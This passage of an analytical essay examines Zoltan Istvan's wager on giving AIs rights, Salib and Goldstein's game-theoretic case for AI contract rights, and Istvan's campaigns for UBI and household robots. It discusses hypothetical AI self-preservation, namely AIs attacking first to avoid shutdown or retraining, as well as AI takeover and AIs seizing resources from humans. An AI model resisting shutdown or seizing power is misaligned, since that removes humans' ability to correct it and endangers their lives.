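2. A godlike AI could reward people, perhaps with eternal happiness, or wipe them out.
3. Its choice could depend on how people treated AI during its development.
4. People probably cannot protect themselves by stopping AI, ignoring it or merging with it.
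5. So people should prepare to give robots rights, kindness and support when their intelligence begins to rival ours.

Smith's point about equals does not affect this argument, because a machine could kill us without being our equal or feeling anything. The sentence about women's suffrage that Smith quotes against Istvan comes from the opening of the essay, where Istvan describes a debate he then sets aside.

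The basilisk adds very little. Once a superintelligence can punish people, it already exists, so it gains nothing by punishing them for failing to create it. There is also no reason to expect this AI rather than one that punishes the people who built it. Anyone who really feared the basilisk would be unwise to call for a halt to superintelligence.

The comparison with Pascal is more useful, partly because of how the two bets differ. Believing in God does not affect whether God exists or what God is like, but people are building AI, so Istvan's bettors have some influence over how it turns out. They could also make things worse, since an AI with rights may be harder to control.

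### When the bet pays

Istvan gives no figures, but a simple reconstruction shows what his bet depends on. Giving AIs rights is worthwhile if

*s* × (*d* − *u*) × *L* > *c*

where

- *s* is the chance that superintelligence arrives;
- *d* is how much good treatment lowers the chance that it harms us;
- *u* is how much the loss of control raises that chance;
- *L* is how much we would lose if it did harm us;
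- *c* is what the rights cost us in the meantime.

Suppose that *s* is 0.5, *L* is 100, *c* is 1 and *d* is 0.05. If *u* is 0.01, the expected benefit is 0.5 × 0.04 × 100 = 2, which is more than *c*, so the bet is worth making. It breaks even when *u* is 0.03, and if *u* is 0.04 the expected benefit is only 0.5, which is too low. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones, but in this example raising *u* by three percentage points is enough to reverse the answer.

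Unlike Pascal, Istvan cannot rely on the size of the prize, because a larger *L* makes rights more attractive if *d* is greater than *u*, but more dangerous if *u* is greater than *d*. Saying that humanity's survival is at stake therefore does not help to decide whether to make the bet. Loss of control is also the theme of the Future of Life Institute's *Give AI Rights, Lose Control Forever*, a December 2026 podcast episode with Anthony Aguirre.

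It makes sense to consider each right separately. A rule against pointless cruelty to AIs gives them no power, so *u* is close to zero, and even a small *d* could justify it. A right never to be switched off is much riskier, because switching an AI off may be the only way to correct a mistake. Istvan recommends both rights and kindness, but the case for kindness is far stronger.

His estimate of *d* depends on his hope that an AI will be grateful to us "as its compassionate creators". Humans probably feel gratitude because their ancestors depended on one another and did better by returning favours. A superintelligence might not need others in this way, although one that learned from human writing could pick up something like gratitude. Istvan also predicted that AIs would adopt his Three Laws. If he was right, an AI would put its survival and power before any gratitude, and *d* would be close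 to zero.

Gratitude also depends on motive, and people feel less of it for something given out of fear than for something given out of kindness. A superintelligence that had read Istvan's argument in Newsweek would know that he recommended rights as a way of "ensuring humanity's future security".

Hinton shares the fear behind the wager but proposes a different remedy. He told the Telegraph that we should make AIs "so they really care about us", and that otherwise "we're toast". If engineers learn to do this, an AI could care about people whether or not it had rights. Istvan's wager matters most if they fail, and it then relies on the AI developing gratitude by itself.

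Even a grateful superintelligence might leave people with little say in their own lives. Hughes (2026), in *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, takes this point from the bioethicist Nick Agar, who argued that being subject to a power we cannot understand threatens our autonomy even if it means well. Hughes, a transhumanist, disagreed with Agar about enhanced humans for 15 years, but he thinks the argument applies to alien machine minds and wants "a strict immigration policy" for them.

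### Bargaining without gratitude

Salib and Goldstein (2026) also defend AI rights as a way of protecting humans, but their argument in *AI Rights for Human Safety* does not depend on gratitude. Salib is a law professor and Goldstein is a philosopher. They propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations can. Their argument applies to any AI that has goals and responds to incentives, whether or not it is conscious.

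They begin with current law, under which an AI is property. Owners will want to switch off or retrain an AI whose goals differ from theirs, so the AI has a reason to attack first, and so do the humans. Their model is a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets 3,000 if both keep the peace. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing, and if both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up worse off than if they had kept the peace.

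Threatening the AI with punishment does not help, because it already expects people to destroy it. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that rights against deletion or mistreatment would be enough on their own. Such rights benefit AIs but disadvantage humans, so an AI would suspect that people would eventually take them back. Istvan's Article 1 grants similar rights when it promises AIs an end to suffering and an indefinite life.

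Trade is different because both sides gain from it. An AI might invent a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. In the model, each deal is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 deals both have earned more than the 5,000 they could have won by attacking. An attack would end the trade, so both sides have a selfish reason to keep the peace.

The model leaves out discounting, the practice of valuing later gains less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein think that including it would generally just mean more deals are needed. But if each deal is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000 in total, so no number of deals is enough. An AI that expected to have no use for humans soon would reason in much the same way. Their argument works better if deals are so frequent that the value hardly falls from one to the next, which is plausible if AIs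 and humans make billions of them.

They accept that peace is not guaranteed. If either side expects an attack, attacking is still its best response, so the two have to trust each other enough to start trading. They think a law recognising AI contracts would help by showing that humans intended to cooperate.

Their argument also differs from Istvan's in that it concerns AIs of roughly human ability, which could do great damage but could not be sure of winning a war. Istvan's wager is about a superintelligence that might be thousands of times more powerful than humans. A superintelligence that was certain to win would keep the peace only if it wanted something that people could provide.

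Salib and Goldstein argue that it might. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour will pay an accountant to do her taxes even if she could do them faster herself, because her time is worth more elsewhere. Similarly, an AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers rather than use its own computing power on the job. But they concede that an AI short of energy, which people also need, would have a strong incentive to take all of it and "let humans starve in the dark".

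So trade could keep the peace for a while, perhaps a long while, but it offers less protection against the superintelligence Istvan fears most. It also requires a different list of rights from his. Salib and Goldstein would not let AIs copy themselves freely or keep their activities private, and would not give them a right to improve themselves, because each of these could suddenly make AIs much more powerful. Istvan's original Bill does not cover contracts or property, and it grants a right to self-improvement in both Articles 1 and 3.

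## How his views on AI became campaign policy

Since the first of his four campaigns, Istvan has supported a universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to every eligible person whether or not they work. His main reason is that he expects machines to take people's jobs. But he has changed his mind about how to pay for it and how much to tell voters about the dangers of AI.

### 2016: the Transhumanist Party

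In late 2015 Istvan publicised his run for president by driving a bus shaped like a coffin from San Francisco to Washington, where he delivered the Transhumanist Bill of Rights. His 20-point platform proposed a universal basic income and moving money from the military to science and medicine. He went further in a Motherboard column, *Eliminating money taxes and ownership will bring forth technoutopia*, which praised the futurist Jacque Fresco's plan for a "resource-based economy", in which "one day no one will work but everyone has plenty". He acknowledged that the whole world would have to take part.

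The proposal to take money from the military is hard to reconcile with Istvan's own AI Imperative, which relied on the military to win the race to superintelligence. Steve Fuller, a sociologist who writes about transhumanism, praised the party's bill of rights for making morphological freedom central, but thought the party was too critical of the Department of Defense. He saw the department as a possible ally in enhancing humans and reducing existential risks, a view closer to Istvan's columns than to his campaign.

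Some transhumanists did not want Istvan to speak for them. In October 2015 Amon Twyman, who then led the UK Transhumanist Party, published a blog post distancing his party from the campaign. Istvan had founded the American party and announced his candidacy at almost the same time, so its members had little chance to choose another candidate. After the election, Gennady Stolyarov became the American party's chairman, and its members voted on a new platform.

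Istvan's name was not on the ballot in any state. He received 95 write-in votes.

### 2018: a basic income from federal land

Istvan joined the Libertarian Party for his next campaign, a run for governor of California. He told Merion West, an online magazine, in August 2017 that transhumanists and libertarians both believe in morphological freedom and don't want government to interfere with science. Libertarians were harder to persuade on a basic income. In an essay carried by the Lifeboat Foundation, he acknowledged that his Libertarian friends thought only higher taxes could pay for one.

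His answer was the Federal Land Dividend. California would lease out about 45 million acres of federal land, excluding the national parks, and share the rent among its 13 million households. He told Merion West that each household would get $56,000 a year. In Basic Income News' *Interview California gubernatorial candidate proposes state wide basic income* (2017), he said the land would be "leased, not sold", and that tenants would have to return it in the same condition or better.

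These figures imply $728 billion a year in rent, or about $16,000 an acre. Irrigated farmland in California rents for several hundred dollars an acre, and much of the federal land is desert, mountain or forest. Tenants might pay far more to build a city or dig a mine, but they could hardly return the land as they found it afterwards. A governor also could not lease federal land without the federal government's agreement. Istvan's essay mentioned the need to "cut deals", but he told Merion West that he could introduce the plan on his first day in office.

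He described a national version to Merion West that December. He valued the country's federal land at $150 trillion to $180 trillion, about half a million dollars for every American, and said leasing it would pay each of them about $1,700 a month. For 300 million people, that comes to about $6 trillion a year, nearly a third of US GDP in 2017. Land he called "mostly empty" seems unlikely to earn that much.

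Basic Income News raised a different concern, about what private developers would do to the land once they had access. Istvan, who once worked for the conservation group WildAid, replied that feeding and educating people mattered more than preserving the environment, and that green technology could preserve it anyway.

Istvan saw no need to regulate AI yet, because he thought it would not approach human intelligence for another ten years. When it did, he told Merion West, "someone is going to have to step in", since people probably did not want another species as smart as themselves on the planet. He hoped brain implants would solve the problem by connecting people to the AI.

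Istvan won 14,462 votes, or 0.2% of the total, in the June 2018 primary, according to the official count reproduced by California Target Book. He finished 15th of the 27 candidates on the ballot, ahead of the other Libertarian.

### 2020: the Republican primaries

Istvan had planned to seek the Libertarian nomination for president in 2020 but instead ran against Donald Trump for the Republican nomination. In December 2017, he had told Merion West that jobs were being lost to machines, not to immigrants as Trump claimed. He wanted to admit more immigrants and pay everyone a land dividend. He expected automation to eliminate so many jobs by 2020 that politicians could no longer pretend immigration was the cause. American unemployment was close to a fifty-year low at the start of that year, and the pandemic, not automation, then drove it up. In 2019, the year he entered the race, he was also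 asking Congress to discuss rights for AIs.

He received about 0.07% of the national Republican vote, or roughly 13,500 of 19.3 million votes. He did better in some places where he was on the ballot. The Colorado Secretary of State recorded 181 votes for him out of 42,034 in Adams County (0.4%) and 377 out of 62,022 in Arapahoe County (0.6%), though he finished last of six in both. The national share is lower partly because it includes states where Republicans could not vote for him.

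### 2026: "One robot, one household"

Istvan announced a second run for governor on 29 April 2025, this time as a Democrat, according to his campaign's *News & Events* page (2025). He said he chose the party because anyone else running in California is "not going to win" (quoted by Nelson in *Why Democrat Zoltan Istvan Is Backing Basic Income, Home Robots*).

AI was now the centre of his platform. On the *Issues* page of Zoltan Istvan's campaign, he promised:

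- a UBI for every US citizen living legally in California, which he would fund by taxing robots and AI that take human jobs, and from government land, natural resources and cryptocurrency;
- at least one full-sized humanoid robot for every home within four years, free or on a lease, to cook, clean, drive, babysit and, "when possible", go to work in its owner's place;
- a plan for a working week of one or two days;
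- schools that put more weight on creativity and practical skills, since few if any jobs would be left in five to ten years;
- police technology that recognises faces and predicts crimes before people commit them.

He admitted to Shapira that he had softened his proposal to a working week of one or two days as "a way to make people think I'm not too crazy". In December 2017 he had said that people should work and that lazy people didn't deserve nice things, but now he said, "I don't want anyone to work ever again." The podcast Extrapolate, introducing him in *AI Will Take Your Job*, attributed the change to AI, which it said had pushed him away from "pre-AI" economic thinking. But in 2016 he had already hoped for a world without work, so the views of his Libertarian years look more like the exception.

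The robot pledge also varied. He told Shapira of a plan to "lend, lease, or sell" the robots, but a robot that people have to buy is not much of a benefit. Sending it to work is also a doubtful way to earn a living, because an employer who wants a robot can buy one and keep the wages.

### Forecasts of robots and job losses

Istvan's campaign predicted that AI would surpass human intelligence in 2025 and that manufacturers would produce tens of millions of humanoid robots, smarter and more agile than people, during 2026. It also predicted that robots would start to dominate most workplaces by 2027 and replace half of California's workers by 2030.

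The forecast for 2025 was too early, but perhaps not by much. That year AI could outscore most people in many exams, but it often failed at long tasks that an ordinary employee could finish. By late 2026 it was proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades but still misreading pictures that people understand easily, so whether it has surpassed human intelligence now depends on which abilities count.

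The robot forecast was wrong by a huge margin. By most industry estimates, manufacturers shipped fewer than 20,000 humanoid robots in 2025, so meeting the forecast would have required them to increase output about a thousandfold in a year. In February 2026 Istvan told Shapira that people would see robots everywhere in 18 to 24 months, which already moved the date back to late 2027 or early 2028. He cited Tesla's decision to stop making two of its cars and turn to robots. That decision is good evidence that Tesla expects a large market, but little evidence of how soon.

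It is too early to judge the forecasts for 2027 and 2030. Most Californians who want a job still have one. Software alone can replace an office worker, but replacing half of the state's workers in four years would also require automating a great deal of physical work. Istvan conceded to Shapira that he "might be a year early".

### What a basic income would cost

Istvan's campaign did not say how large the UBI would be. Paying every adult citizen $1,000 a month, for example, would cost California about $301 billion a year. This estimate uses the 25,119,238 people eligible to vote in 2018, from official figures in California Target Book, which is close to the number of adult citizens then and somewhat below the number now. The whole state budget for 2025–26 was about $321 billion, including a general fund of about $228 billion, so the state would have to nearly double its spending or give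 up most of what it does now.

Leasing the land would not raise nearly enough. To bring in $301 billion a year, the 45 million acres would have to earn about $6,700 each, still many times the rent of good farmland. Istvan nevertheless told Shapira that land could provide $1,500 to $1,800, about the same as the monthly figure he gave in 2017.

A robot tax is more promising, but only in the future he predicts. California has roughly 18 million workers. If machines replaced half of them, the tax would have to raise about $33,000 a year for each lost job, which is less than half the average wage in the state. Companies that no longer paid those wages might well be able to afford it. But the state would also lose those workers' income tax, and income tax is its largest source of revenue.

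The tax also raises little money until people have lost their jobs. If machines had replaced only one worker in a hundred, the same rate would bring in about $6 billion, enough for $20 a month each. Istvan promised to start work on a permanent UBI on his first day, so he would have needed another source of money in the early years. He told Nelson that he cared less about the method than about acting before people who had lost their jobs were "picking up the pitchforks".

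Giving a robot to each of 13 million households would cost a further $260 billion at an assumed price of $20,000 each, more than a year's general fund. The state could recover some of this by leasing the robots, but the payments would come from households that Istvan expects to be losing their wages.

### Fioretti's ridicule and Steyer's rival plan

The writer Marco Fioretti first heard of Istvan through one of Istvan's posts about UBI, then looked up his programme. In *AI e UBI, favole e granchi da aspirante Governatore della California*, Fioretti (2025) wrote that the sections on AI and UBI might work as the plot of a political satire, but were "funny in all the wrong ways" as a real programme. That verdict is fair on the robot forecast and the land leases, but too harsh on the idea of taxing AI and sharing the proceeds, which a much better-funded candidate soon also proposed.

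Tom Steyer, a billionaire hedge fund founder, was also running for governor as a Democrat. In *Tom's AI Plan* (2026), his campaign said that Californians want "jobs, not universal basic income". Steyer promised hundreds of thousands of jobs that he believed AI could not do, in fields such as child care, nursing, teaching, construction and driving. But he also wanted to tax businesses' use of AI by the token, the small unit of text that a model processes. The money would go into a state investment fund, which would pay for training and send cash dividends to Californians.

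Steyer rejected a UBI and then proposed regular payments funded by AI, though he did not promise that anyone could live on them. His token tax is better designed than Istvan's tax in one respect, because it requires only a record of how much AI a business uses. Istvan's requires deciding which machine has taken whose job, which is difficult, particularly in a new company that never employed people. Steyer's list of safe jobs is less convincing, since it includes truck drivers and driverless trucks already carry freight in Texas. If Istvan is right that robots will take people's jobs but wrong about when, Steyer's jobs would give people work for some years but not permanently.

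### A libertarian who wants a halt

As a Libertarian candidate in 2018, Istvan opposed stopping science, but by 2025 he was asking governments to halt superintelligence. These positions are more consistent than they seem. Morphological freedom does not include a right to hurt other people, so a libertarian can object to a company building a superintelligence if, as Istvan estimates, doing so risks everyone's lives. Istvan had also told Merion West in 2017 that someone would have to step in when AI came close to human intelligence.

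His plans for the police are harder to reconcile with his old libertarian principles. Cameras that identify everyone and software that picks out future criminals would give the state a great deal of power over people who have done nothing wrong, and he cannot use the risk of extinction to justify them. By 2026 he no longer claimed to be a libertarian and described himself to Shapira as a right-leaning Democrat.

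### Fearing AI and promising robots

Istvan explains the other apparent contradiction, between his fear of AI and his promise of a robot in every home, by saying that he welcomes AI but not superintelligence. The distinction is reasonable for housework, since a robot with good hands and some common sense could wash dishes without being superintelligent.

But his campaign predicted robots smarter than people, and he wanted them to do their owners' jobs as well as housework. A fleet of 13 million such robots would also make an AI takeover easier. A hostile AI confined to data centres would need people to act for it, or would have to gain control of machines that could. Istvan's plan would put one of these machines in every home, where it would also look after children. He could reduce the danger by requiring that the robots have limited abilities and work without a network connection, but his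 platform had no such condition.

It had nothing about halting superintelligence either. Istvan told Shapira that he had begun the campaign with "a much more focused doomsday message", but it got little response, so he turned to basic income and the space industry. When he asked 33 people at a mall in Santa Monica about their concerns, most put affordability and avoiding homelessness first. He said that someone cashing a welfare cheque did not want to hear about a mansion full of AI experts. Preventing extinction would be "an absolute top priority" if he won, he told Shapira, but campaigning on it would make him "lose immediately".

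Shapira called this "a little bit of a Trojan horse strategy". Istvan was open about his views. He had published his call for a halt and had told Nelson that people couldn't just launch superintelligence and hope for the best. But a voter who read only his platform would not have learned what he intended to prioritize. The strategy would also have weakened his position as governor, because he could not have claimed that Californians had voted for a halt.

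He withdrew in February 2026, before the primary, because he did not think he was competitive. Tom Steyer stayed in the race and lost. In June the Republican Steve Hilton and the Democrat Xavier Becerra took the two places in the general election, as Mallon (2026) reported in *Billionare Tom Steyer ends California governor campaign after falling short*.
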